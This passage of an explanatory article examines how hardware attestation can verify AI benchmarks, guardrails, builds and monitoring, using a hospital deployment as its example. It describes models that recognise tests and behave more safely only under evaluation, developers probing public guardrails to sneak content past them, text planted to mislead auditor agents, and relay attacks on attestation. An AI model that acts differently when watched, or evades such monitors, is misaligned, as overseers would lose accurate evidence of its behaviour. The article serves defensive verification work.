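The provider could also ask the model the same question 20 times and show a regulator only the best attested answer. A nonce, a random number chosen in advance by whoever checks the report, normally prevents someone from reusing an old one. But the regulator may look at the evidence months later and can't supply a nonce for each question beforehand. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish nonces that expire after a set time, or demand evidence for whole chat sessions, which would also show the earlier questions.

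### When several parties hold secrets

The hospital may also want to know whether the auditor's 500 questions appeared in the training data. A program could compare the two and sign the number of matches, but it would need both the provider's dataset and the auditor's questions, which are secret. The benchmark needs the questions and the model's weights. For each combination, the parties must decide which TEE receives which secret, which report the secret's owner checks first, and who gets the result.

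According to *Cove*, the framework of reusable audit steps, existing projects must re-establish the chain of trust whenever the parties, the secrets or the trust assumptions change. *Cove*'s building blocks join attested computations into workflows with several stages and parties.

Cove describes three applications of increasing complexity. The first, "capability-attested inference", as the name suggests, accompanies a model's answer with evidence of what that model can do. This resembles the last two rows of the hospital's chain. The second is the attested confidential benchmark, much like the design by Schnabl and colleagues. The third, "bilateral capability verification", presumably lets two developers check each other's models without either revealing its own.

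Cove's developers have demonstrated only the benchmark from start to finish, using dstack, Phala's software for running applications in Intel TDX virtual machines. Building several audits on dstack saves work, but a flaw in it could affect all of them. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* reported that the library for checking attestation reports didn't check whether certificates had been revoked, so a relying party using it could accept a report signed with a key that Intel no longer vouches for. The audit also found incomplete checks for debug mode, which weakens a TEE's protection so that developers can look inside. Phala may have fixed these problems since, but they show that the checking software needs as much scrutiny as the program it checks.

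*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to keep programs in the same confidential virtual machine from reading one another's data. The system puts each party's code in its own sandbox and adds a list of the participants, the permitted connections between programs and the permitted outputs. The attestation covers this list, which nobody can change while the machine runs. The slowdown ranged from negligible to about a factor of two, depending on how the program accessed memory. A restriction like this would have been useful in the Gemini trial, where AVERI had to trust that Google's hidden code wouldn't send its prompts elsewhere. It is not yet known whether a large model's software could run in such a sandbox at an acceptable speed.

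### What a program can't calculate

Duddu and colleagues write that Laminator can attest any property that Python code can express. That includes an accuracy score, the share of women in a dataset, or the number of test questions that also appear word for word in the training data. Laminator can't attest whether the patients consented to the use of their records, because the dataset doesn't contain that information. Someone outside the TEE has to investigate and sign a certificate for the dataset's hash, and the relying party can add that certificate to the chain. The hospital then trusts the signer for the claim about consent, and the hardware for the claims about computation.

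Other properties have names that suggest more than the calculation measures. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women ask a model whether they need urgent care, and 300 of the men and 100 of the women do. If the model refers 200 people from each group, the referral rates are equal and demographic parity is perfect, but the model has missed at least 100 men who needed care. A model that referred exactly the right people would have a gap of 20 percentage points. An attestation can prove either figure, but the hospital has to decide whether demographic parity is the right definition of fairness for its purpose.

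The program may also contain mistakes. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's record can influence the model. An attestation can confirm that the provider used a particular implementation, but not that the implementation is correct. Researchers have found bugs in such software.

The claim that a model is safe is even harder to attest. A regulator could define an acceptable model as one that gives harmful answers to no more than 3% of the prompts in test 64, and a TEE could check that rule. But people would still have to choose the prompts, decide what counts as harmful and defend the 3% limit. The model might also do badly in situations the test leaves out.

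*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tries to extend attestation to qualitative properties that are hard to write as a formula, such as the logic of a private codebase. An auditor agent examines the material, and the system attests the agent's reasoning. This could help when the owner won't let human reviewers see the material. The evidence would establish which agent reached the verdict and what material it examined, but the relying party would still need a reason to trust the agent's judgement. The owner might even plant text in the material to mislead the agent.

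## Can attestation show that a safeguard was applied in use?

Suppose the provider responds to its 2% score by adding a filter that reads every answer and blocks dangerous dosing advice. An auditor can test the filter on 500 prompts, but the test can't show whether the filter was running on the July morning when a nurse asked about morphine. To know that, the hospital needs evidence about the service as it answers each request, including requests that no auditor tested.

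An attestation report can show that a safeguard, such as a filter, was applied in use if the program meets three conditions. First, the measurement has to cover the filter's settings as well as its code, or the provider could raise the blocking threshold until nothing triggers it. Second, the measured code has to be on the only path between the user and the model. If a request can reach the model through another program, the report doesn't show that the answer was filtered. Third, the program has to check every request and withhold the answer when a check doesn't finish. If it lets answers through when it is overloaded, the report won't reveal the missed checks, because the measurement stays the same.

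Somebody has to read the code to check whether it meets these conditions, and the hospital still needs a test of how well the filter works.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan tasks and carry them out with tools such as web search. A developer might run an agent as a bot on a messaging service and claim that a guardrail, software that checks the agent's replies and actions, screens everything it sends. Users have to take the developer's word for this because the agent's prompts and settings are usually trade secrets.

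The system, published in March 2026, puts a wrapper program inside an AWS Nitro Enclave. The wrapper contains an open-source guardrail and its settings, and all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including its tool use, pass through the wrapper. The enclave measures the wrapper at startup. The developer loads the private agent afterwards, so the agent stays secret but the measurement doesn't cover it.

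For each message, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and hashes the message together with the final reply. The Nitro system signs a report containing that hash and the wrapper's measurement. The user checks the signature and measurement, then hashes the message and reply and compares the result with the hash in the report. The wrapper's source code and Amazon's certificate are public, so the user can do this offline, without relying on the developer or an outside checking service.

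Jin and colleagues tampered with the guardrail's code 10 times, with the report 100 times and with the reply 100 times. The check detected the tampering every time. These trials confirm that the hashing and signing work, but they don't test whether a hostile agent could get around the wrapper from inside the enclave. An agent that could run its own commands there might disable the guardrail after the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only prompts, which can't run as programs.

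All the language models in the experiments ran outside the enclave. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and one of the guardrails was Llama Guard 3, a classifier with 8 billion weights that the wrapper reached through the commercial service OpenRouter. The attestation therefore shows that the wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter and acted on the verdict it returned, but the user has to trust OpenRouter to run the real Llama Guard. This is the model substitution problem again. A developer could avoid it by running the classifier on a confidential GPU, since models of that size already run there.

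### What the proof costs

The other guardrail, Loki, looks up factual claims on the web. The table shows average times for both, using test messages from ToxicChat for Llama Guard and a set of factual questions for Loki.

| Step | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Agent's reply to a ToxicChat message | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
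| Loki check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Agent's reply to a factual question | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |
| Producing the attestation report | 0.10 s | None | |
| User's check of the report | 0.005 s | None | |

The paper gives an average slowdown of 34%, which matches the two ToxicChat rows. The average of all four rows is 30%. Both figures are imprecise because the times varied a lot between messages. The steps add up to about 3.5 seconds with proof and 2.5 without for a reply that Llama Guard has checked. With Loki, they add up to about 23 seconds with proof and 18 without, and most of that time is spent on fact-checking.

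The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that can run the same agent. It costs more mainly because the enclave has to keep its whole operating system and all its software in memory. The difference is about $130 a month, before fees for the outside models. A business could easily afford that difference, but a hobbyist might not.

### A guardrail can run and still fail

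In the same experiments, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. If the hospital's filter caught harmful answers at the same rate, and 200 of the model's 10,000 answers were harmful, the filter would stop 108 of them. The other 92 would reach the hospital, each with a valid proof that the filter had checked it.

Rather than rely on chance, a dishonest developer could study a copy of the guardrail to find content that gets past it, because the code must be public for users to verify it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers and still presents a genuine proof. They warn that the proof "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety". They recommend that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested thoroughly, because most users can't judge a guardrail from its code.

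The system also depends on someone checking the proof. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, users could ask the bot for its proof at any time. A developer could send unscreened replies to people who never ask, so a proof for one reply is no evidence about the others. The user's software would have to check automatically to cover every request.

### Services that check before sending data

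Apple, Meta and Google already run services in which software on the user's phone makes a similar check. Its purpose is to protect the user's privacy, so it happens before their data leaves the phone.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a software release in a public transparency log can read it. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry. A release can therefore be in use for some time before outsiders can examine it, but Apple can't later deny having used it.

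Apple also left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a server or record what it is doing. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the machine.

Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it was extending the service to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel TDX. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

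WhatsApp has a similar service for tasks such as summarising messages. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the phone compares the server's measurements with a third party's ledger before it sends a request. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that the internet company Cloudflare currently keeps this ledger. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes the aim as "purpose limitation", meaning the server can use the data only for the stated task. This depends on measuring everything that affects the server's behaviour, and the security company Trail of Bits found gaps in those measurements when it reviewed the system.

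Google's version gives the user less direct evidence. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the company publishes hashes of its server software in a ledger. But *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group, found that the phone relies on Google's own systems to check the servers. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into Google's software. An internal Google service holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers that another internal system, Borg Prime, has approved after checking their attestation.

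Anderson and colleagues concluded that this protects users well against a rogue employee. Google as a whole could still read the data, for example by making Borg Prime approve a modified server. Anderson and colleagues considered this unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that run the model. Google said later releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

This service is also the closest match to the hospital's filter. Anderson and colleagues explain that the model's answer goes through servers called AI Safety Modules, which check it against Google's policies and look for copyrighted material. The modules run in TEEs. Google thus already runs every answer through a safety filter inside attested hardware, but the phone can't verify which filter Google uses.

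Smaller companies can now build the same kind of check. In June 2026, Google Cloud announced open-source tools that let an application verify a server's TEE before sending it encrypted prompts (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*). The hospital's own software could use such tools. That would improve on the Apple and WhatsApp services, where the company that runs the server also writes the software that checks it.

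### Adding a safety rule

Private inference services use attestation mainly to rule out certain actions, such as copying a user's messages. Gloria Z proposes also using it to require safeguards. The attested program would pass every request through safety classifiers and send flagged conversations to a second private system, which would decide what to do under its own published rules. The program could also require proof of age from an outside identity checker without learning who the user is. An auditor could confirm that the rules are in place by requesting attestation from the provider's servers and reading their code, without seeing anyone's conversations.

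Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it optional to let users trace how a program handles their data. Users who can't do this must trust the model's owner. A safety rule needs an equivalent check, because the rule is often meant to bind the model's owner.

The parts of such a system are at different stages of development. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) presents the nearest research prototype for monitoring.

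| Safeguard | Nearest example | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on every answer | Google's AI Safety Modules | In use, but the user's phone can't verify the filter directly |
| Limits on what operators can log | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use, with published software |
| Anonymous statistics about use | Google's confidential analytics | In use, with open-source software |
| Proof to a user that a particular guardrail ran | Jin and colleagues | Prototype |
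| Signed verdict from a monitoring model | Duddu and He | Prototype |
| Required classifiers, access controls and a public audit log in one service | Gloria Z | Proposal |

Google's analytics combine many users' data inside a TEE and release only anonymous totals. A provider could use the same method to report how often its filter blocked an answer, without revealing which users were involved.

Duddu and He ran models with 7 to 9 billion weights on an NVIDIA H100 attached to an Intel TDX virtual machine. A second model, Qwen3-8B, checks each output for details that the data's owner has marked as sensitive. If it finds any, the system rewrites the output before releasing it. The TEE signs the monitor's verdict together with a hash that identifies the output, so a regulator could confirm that a particular monitor had approved a particular answer. This prototype enforces a privacy rule, but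 the signing step would be the same for a rule about dosing advice.

They report that almost no sensitive details got through and that the models lost less than 6 percentage points on unrelated benchmarks. But they also used Qwen3-8B to grade the outputs for indirect leaks, so the grader may miss the same kinds of leaks as the monitor.

They also avoided needing a separate hardware signature for every result. The TEE hashes each result, then repeatedly hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left, which the hardware signs. With 1,024 results, each party needs only its own result and ten hashes to confirm that the signature covers it.

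### Keeping a log that nobody can edit

Under Gloria Z's proposal, the program would also record basic facts about each request and regularly post a summary to a transparency log. The provider controls the disk and the network, so it might delete an embarrassing entry before posting. The program can make deletions visible by chaining the entries with the same rule that measured boot uses. In the two-digit version, entries with the hashes 12, 45 and 83 give a final value of 86. Without the middle entry, the value would be 67.

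Cutting off the end of the log is harder to detect, because the first two entries alone give 29, which is the correct value for a log of two requests. The program could guard against this by holding back its answers until the public log has confirmed receipt of the latest value. That would add a delay, which the provider could reduce by posting entries in batches.

The log entries must not expose the conversations either. A hash hides a long medical history well enough, but anyone could guess a short prompt such as "maximum paracetamol dose" and check whether its hash appears in the log. To prevent this, the TEE would have to mix a secret random value into each hash.

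A more basic difference between privacy rules and safety rules is that users want privacy, so their phones can enforce it by sending nothing to a server that fails the check. Someone looking for help with a weapon, however, would welcome a server without a filter. The provider can make its filter harder to remove by releasing the decryption key for the weights only to TEEs that run the filter. This should stop a cloud company or a rogue employee from removing it, but the provider itself can still avoid the rule by running the model on an unattested machine.

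### An auditor in a box

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a user who splits a dangerous request into several harmless-looking ones. To catch this, the provider has to keep conversations and review them together. But customers with sensitive data may insist on "zero data retention", meaning the provider stores nothing. As a compromise, the proposed "auditor-in-a-box" runs an openly available language model inside a TEE to apply a monitoring rule both sides have agreed on.

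The two sides first write a plan that lists the inputs, every step and the permitted outputs. A step can be ordinary code or an exact prompt for the model. As with PySyft, the TEE runs nothing until both sides have approved the plan, and it releases only the outputs they agreed on. But here the rule can be a question in plain English, such as whether any user has tried to learn how to make a toxin.

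In the hospital's case, the provider would keep the conversations encrypted under a key that only the TEE holds. A published policy might allow monitoring only for weapons. When the provider submits a question, the model first checks it against the policy and stops if it is out of scope. Otherwise, the model applies the question to the conversations. Ordinary code then scans the result for personal details, and the provider sees the result only if it passes a further check against the policy.

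With ordinary monitoring, the hospital can't tell whether the provider is searching for weapon recipes or for staff with particular political views, because the two searches differ only in the wording of the prompt. The new arrangement would limit such searches, but the conversations would still be stored, so a flaw in the TEE could expose months of them at once.

The limit on outputs is the strongest part of the design. If the code allows only a yes or a no, each run can release at most one bit of information, whatever the model does. The plan also needs a limit on the number of runs, since 1,000 different questions could release 1,000 bits. The check on scope is weaker because it depends on a language model's judgement.

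The other proposed use is recurring checks on AI companies. An outside evaluator would work inside the company for a time, with access to its data and code, and decide which questions matter, such as whether the company trains its model on the model's own written reasoning. The evaluator would turn the question into a plan, and the TEE would then release one yes or no each week, or 52 bits a year. A "no" would cover only the records connected to the TEE, so the company could do the forbidden training elsewhere. The evaluator would therefore have to return periodically to check that the TEE is still connected to the real systems and look for new questions.

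### False alarms and doctored evidence

Whoever supplies the records might edit them first. Conversations from an attested service would be harder to alter, because the serving TEE could sign each one when recording it. A company's internal documents usually aren't signed this way.

Even when the records are accurate, some of the flags will be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100,000 conversations involve a real attempt to make a weapon, and the model catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The provider would get about 1,000 false alarms and 9 correct flags. The design lets the flagged party appeal by submitting more context or a better question, and the model then judges again inside the TEE. A public ledger records successful and failed appeals, so that repeated attempts to find a wording that works are on record.

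The designers argue that appeals make it practical to set the monitor to be oversensitive. This seems optimistic for rare events, because the hospital would have to answer about 1,000 flags a month if the example covered one month's conversations. They also assume that a wrongly flagged party can always find evidence to clear itself, but a hospital may have nothing to show why a nurse asked an odd question.

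An open model creates the same difficulty as the open-source guardrail. Both sides can examine it, but either can also practise on a copy to find text that misleads it. A secret model would be harder to practise against, but the hospital would have to trust something it can't inspect, and the model could pass on hidden information through deliberate false alarms. Acting only on a majority vote of several models from different auditors might reduce that risk.

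The prototype has a web page for writing and signing plans, and runs in a confidential virtual machine from Tinfoil. It can carry out example plans from start to finish. When the developers released it, they considered it ready for light experiments but not for regular use, and were still looking for someone to try it on a real problem.

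## What does a valid attestation leave unproven?

Suppose the chip works as its maker describes and nobody has found a way to break it. The auditor requests a report on the test program, the signature is valid, and the register holds the expected value, 33. The published score could still mislead the hospital for reasons that have little to do with the hardware.

### Settings that nobody measured

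In the earlier boot example, turning on logging changed the register from 33 to 71 because the machine measured its settings file. If the machine reads that file only after the last measurement, the register stays at 33 whether logging is on or off.

Meta's message-summarising service for WhatsApp had this weakness before its launch. The service runs on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings from a 12-week security review, eight of them high-severity.

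Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a vulnerability that a valid attestation did not rule out. After taking its measurement, the TEE loaded a file of environment variables, which are short settings that programs read when they start. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code into a program. An insider at Meta could have used it to copy every message to another server, and the user's phone would still have accepted the attestation. Meta now allows only harmless characters in these settings and rejects dangerous variables by name.

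The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. A virtual machine gets these tables from the hypervisor, the cloud company's software for running virtual machines. A hostile hypervisor could have added a fake device to the tables with permission to read and write protected memory. Meta wrote its own bootloader to check the tables' signatures, so tampering with the tables now changes the measurement.

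As a general rule, Trail of Bits says a TEE should either measure each piece of data it loads or treat that data as hostile. Measuring is safer where possible, because any unexpected value changes the measurement register, while a filter stops only the values its developers thought of. But some settings, such as network addresses, differ between machines, and measuring them would give each machine its own reference value.

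In two other high-severity findings, the software didn't properly check the available evidence. The programs running the language models didn't verify the GPU's attestation, so a valid report from the processor gave no assurance about the GPU, which does most of the computation. The phone also accepted the firmware version stated in the attestation report without checking it. Compromised old firmware could have reported a current version number, so the phone now compares the version with a certificate signed by AMD.

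Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly before the launch. It left the other eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity, and gave a reason for each. That is a fairly good outcome, but it took a lot of outside help. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a separate 115-person-day review of the same service. A small company offering an attested safety benchmark may not be able to pay for two reviews of this size.

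For a safety audit, the most important setting may be the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. A provider could delete an instruction to refuse certain dosing questions and leave the code and weights unchanged. NCC Group notes that the public log for the WhatsApp service contains hashes of both the model's prompts and the TEE images. An auditor could require the same and have the test program sign the system prompt's hash together with the score.

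A valid attestation can leave even the identity of the weights unproven if the hashing scheme is careless. Gloria Z warns that two models with different behaviour could share a hash if the scheme doesn't record how the values fit together. Suppose a program joins two files end to end and hashes the result. Files containing 12 and 345 would give the same hash as files containing 123 and 45, because both pairs join to 12345. Trail of Bits reported a low-severity problem of this kind, in which the hashes of private files didn't preserve the file structure. Hashing each file's name and length along with its contents prevents such collisions.

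### Changes after launch

An attacker who takes over the kernel after launch could replace the test program, or a library it uses, without changing the launch measurement.

The usual precaution is to include as little software as possible that an attacker could use. Gloria Z recommends an image containing only the kernel, the program that starts the system, and the application. The image would have no remote login, command line or tool for installing software.

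Tinfoil, whose confidential virtual machine hosts the auditor-in-a-box prototype, extends the evidence a little beyond launch. The measurement covers a small boot program and commits the machine to a particular configuration file. The boot program runs first, enforces the file's requirements, collects attestations from any attached GPUs and adds the results to the signed report. The report therefore gives a relying party evidence of how the machine was set up as well as what it loaded. It still would not record a break-in an hour later. The Cambridge design reduces that risk by starting a fresh, short-lived TEE for each audit.

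### From source code to binary

The auditor has read the test program's source code, but the measurement contains the hash of a binary, which doesn't prove that the binary was built from that source. In 2020, attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software, and added their own code to its updates. The source code didn't change, so reading it would not have revealed the attack, and many companies and government bodies installed the updates. If SolarWinds had run that software in a TEE, the attestation would have confirmed that the compromised binary was running unaltered.

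A reproducible build lets anyone compile the source again and compare the two binaries. This is hard because compilers and packaging tools record the time, the build folder, or the order in which the disk listed the files. Digital signatures inside a package usually depend on random numbers, so they differ each time. Every library the program uses must be reproducible too. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of its packages that nobody could reproduce fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in 2023.

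Outsiders also need the source code to repeat a build, which a model provider may refuse to publish. Trail of Bits rated WhatsApp's lack of reproducible images a high-severity problem because it hindered outside review. Meta has since made progress, but Trail of Bits still describes full reproducibility as challenging.

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) proposes running the compiler inside a TEE.

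1. A TEE starts from a public image that contains the compiler and a small control program.
2. Inside the TEE, a sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions, hashes them and passes the hash to the control program.
3. The control program stores that hash and refuses any later replacement. Only then does the sandbox start the build.
4. When the build finishes, the sandbox hashes the new binary.
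5. The hardware signs a report containing the image's measurement, the source hash and the binary's hash, and the system posts it to a transparency log.

The order matters because build instructions can run any command, including one that tries to falsify the record. By the time they run, they can no longer change the source hash. In the two-digit example, the signed report might state that source 38 produced binary 31. The auditor has read source 38, and 31 is the hash of the test program in the boot log, so the auditor can now trace the final register value of 33 back to readable code.

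The two methods suit different situations.

| | Reproducible build | Attestable build |
|---|---|---|
| How an outsider checks it | Compiles the source again and compares binaries | Checks a signed report and a log entry |
| Work for the developer | Has to remove every source of variation, and keep doing so | Makes small changes to the build settings |
| Closed source code | Outsiders can't check it | Outsiders can check which source hash produced the binary |
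| Whom the outsider trusts | At least one person who repeated the build, and their machine | The TEE's hardware vendor and the build image |

Hugenroth and colleagues tested their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with eleven pieces of software, including five Debian packages that nobody had managed to build reproducibly. The table gives average times over three runs, excluding the roughly 42 seconds it takes to start an enclave.

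| Software | Sandbox on an ordinary machine | Enclave, standard sandbox | Enclave, hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven projects | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Clang, a large compiler | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |

The standard sandbox made the builds about 14% slower overall. NeoVim built faster in the enclave, probably because the enclave keeps all its files in memory. The hardened sandbox, which intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system, made the builds 62% slower in total. (The paper's introduction lists an overhead of up to 68%.) These slowdowns matter little for a test program that an auditor might compile a few times a year. The rented machine cost about $0.34 an hour plus storage charges, compared with $0.96 for a four-core machine from GitHub's build service.

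An attestable build doesn't show that the source code does what the provider claims. If the provider keeps the source secret, the hospital learns only that binary 31 came from source 38, which it can't read. Someone the hospital trusts has to read source 38 and sign a statement about it. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest using the transparency log to link a security audit to a particular version of the source.

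The compiler could also be malicious. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a back door into the programs it compiles, and into new copies of itself, even when its own source code looks clean. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore recommend making the first build image reproducible and starting from as little existing code as possible. They skip this step in their prototype and treat the whole image, including the compiler, as one large trusted component.

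### Whether the evidence belongs to the connection

So far, the auditor has known which machine it was talking to. In practice, the auditor reaches the TEE over the internet, usually through TLS, the protocol that encrypts a browser's connection to a website. In "attested TLS", the server also presents attestation evidence, and the auditor needs to know that this evidence comes from the machine at the other end of that connection.

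WhatsApp's service originally didn't prove that its attestation reports were recent. The reports contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved and reused its report and connection keys. The attacker could then have run a fake server anywhere and presented the old report to every phone that connected. Meta now includes a random number from each connection in the report.

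A fresh report can still come from a different machine than the one the client is connected to. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, analysed seven ways of tying the evidence to a TLS connection during setup. None prevents a relay attack, in which an attacker passes on genuine evidence from one machine while the client connects to another. The hospital's software could check a valid report from the audited service and then send its prompts to someone else's server, which could be running any model.

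In the analysis, the attacker has already obtained a temporary key generated inside a confidential virtual machine, for example because software leaked it or created it from predictable random numbers. Needing this key makes the attack harder, but attested TLS is partly meant to limit the damage when something else has gone wrong.

The finding has outside support. A peer-reviewed security conference accepted the paper, and the public vulnerability entry lists a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI, one of the affected projects, published a warning in March 2026. In July, an affected draft standard was withdrawn by its authors, and developers archived an implementation that the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had adopted. Another supplier, Privasys, abandoned the method in September. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* had already described ways to divert connections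 in Intel's version of attested TLS and in an earlier draft standard.

Sardar and colleagues also state that Meta's service and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, remain vulnerable. This is their own analysis, in a type of draft that anyone can submit. Their claim about Meta is plausible because they list its updated design under a method that combines a random number from the client with the server's public key, one of the seven combinations that failed. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report but not from relaying a new one.

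They recommend exchanging the evidence after the two sides have set up the encrypted connection. FOSDEM's *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* describes a specification that does this with an existing extension to TLS. Trail of Bits recommended the same general approach to developers. Sardar has an interest in the outcome because he helped present this alternative to the standards body, but Trail of Bits' support suggests that its appeal isn't limited to one research group.

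That standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), has set up a working group to agree on a common method. Under the group's charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, the method must tie the evidence to a connection that uses the current version of TLS, and must allow fresh evidence for each connection. The group must also involve researchers in mathematical analysis of the protocol while it writes the specification, which is a sensible response to a flaw that ordinary reviews missed.

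A finished standard still looks some way off. As of September 2026, the group had adopted only one document, the IETF's draft list of use cases and security goals. The main proposals, including one that still presents evidence during connection set-up, were individual submissions. The group's chairs had said in IETF slides from March that they would judge each proposal against the agreed use cases. Until a standard is finished, a hospital buying an attested service should ask when the software exchanges the evidence and who has analysed that step.

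A list of permitted machines would also help. Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp service would accept a genuine AMD chip that didn't belong to Meta. Meta has since restricted which processors count as trusted and published the identities of its authorised machines in outside logs. An attacker would then need evidence from a listed machine, which should be harder to get than evidence from just any AMD chip.

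### Correct software

Even if the connection is sound and the binary matches the source, the test program may contain a mistake. For example, it might count an answer as harmful only if the answer contains one of 40 phrases, and the list might include "double the dose" but not "twice the dose". If the model gave 25 harmful answers to 500 prompts and the program counted only 10 of them, the TEE would sign a score of 2% when the correct figure was 5%.

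Careful work can still contain such mistakes, like the unsigned score in the Attestable Audits pseudocode. Trail of Bits attributes many of WhatsApp's problems to a lack of "negative testing", which means giving a system bad inputs to check how it responds.

An auditor could do the equivalent by adding 50 answers that doctors have already judged harmful to the program's input and checking that it counts all 50. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that an attestable build could also attest to test results, so the same signed record could show that binary 31 came from source 38 and passed these checks. The tests would cover only mistakes that somebody anticipated. A small program is easier to test thoroughly than a large one.

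The software that runs the model is much bigger than the test program, and providers often want to keep parts of it secret. Gloria Z considers it an open question whether an auditor can judge the software's correctness without seeing those parts. Keeping the weights secret may do little harm, because they are only numbers that the program multiplies. The secret functions in the Gemini trial were a more serious obstacle.

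### What the benchmark measures

A correct program can still measure the wrong thing. Jin and colleagues warned that proving a guardrail ran doesn't prove safety, and the same is true of proving that a score was computed.

The auditor's 500 prompts might all be single questions, while nurses often have long conversations in which they add details and challenge the answers. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 2% of single questions and 10% of questions late in a conversation. If a fifth of the hospital's questions come late in a conversation and the rest are single questions, the overall rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. The attested 2% is correct for the test but understates the hospital's risk by almost half. Testing more single questions would narrow the margin of error around 2% but would not bring the estimate closer to 3.6%.

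The remedy is to compare the test with real use. The provider could count request types inside a TEE and release only the totals, much as Google does with its confidential analytics. The auditor could then adjust the test's mix of prompts to match.

### When a model recognises the test

Benchmarking also relies on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real-world use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

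Attestation works well against a provider that recognises test questions and sends them to a different model, because the hash of the weights would change. It doesn't help when the model itself recognises the questions. The same weights produce cautious behaviour in tests and careless behaviour in use, so the hospital receives exactly the file that the auditor tested.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts when it recognises a test and to 6% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the auditor's prompts, its score is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2%. The rate in the hospital, where there is no test to recognise, would be 6%. The auditor can't correct the score without knowing how often the model recognised the test and how much that changed its answers.

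Keeping prompts secret, as in the Gemini trial, prevents a model from memorising them in advance, but the model could still detect a test from unusually tidy prompts or 500 consecutive questions about overdoses. The auditor could rewrite the prompts to resemble real messages and check whether the share of harmful responses rises. It could also run tools inside the TEE that look for signs of test recognition in the model's internal calculations, although such signs may be hard to interpret.

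With attested inference, the auditor could instead open an ordinary customer account and mix its questions with normal hospital traffic. The signed record with each answer would show that it came from model 51. The provider would have no separate test to prepare for, and the model would have fewer clues that it was being tested, though an unusual question could still reveal the test.

### The machine next door

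A valid report covers one TEE. The company that controls the physical machine can start a second confidential virtual machine beside it, with a different model and no filter, and neither would have any information about the other. This matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to know that a company isn't running a forbidden model anywhere, but hardly at all to a hospital that demands an attestation for each answer it receives.

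Gloria Z considers a data centre whose owner declares its AI work to an inspector. The inspector has to check that each declaration is accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the list is complete. TEEs can help with the first two checks. An inspector can't establish completeness by reading more attestations, because the owner won't submit one for work it wants to hide.

Suppose the data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the owner hides 1% of that capacity.

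- The whole data centre performs 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations a second.
- The hidden 1% performs 10¹⁷ operations a second.
- It reaches 10²⁴ operations after 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and takes the 10²⁴ figure from the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The result depends heavily on the hidden share and on how efficiently the owner uses it. The last column assumes that the hidden GPUs achieve 40% of their maximum speed, since real programs rarely keep every part of a chip busy.

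| Hidden share | Time to 10²⁴ operations at full speed | At 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 1% | 116 days | 289 days |
| 5% | 23 days | 58 days |
| 10% | 12 days | 29 days |

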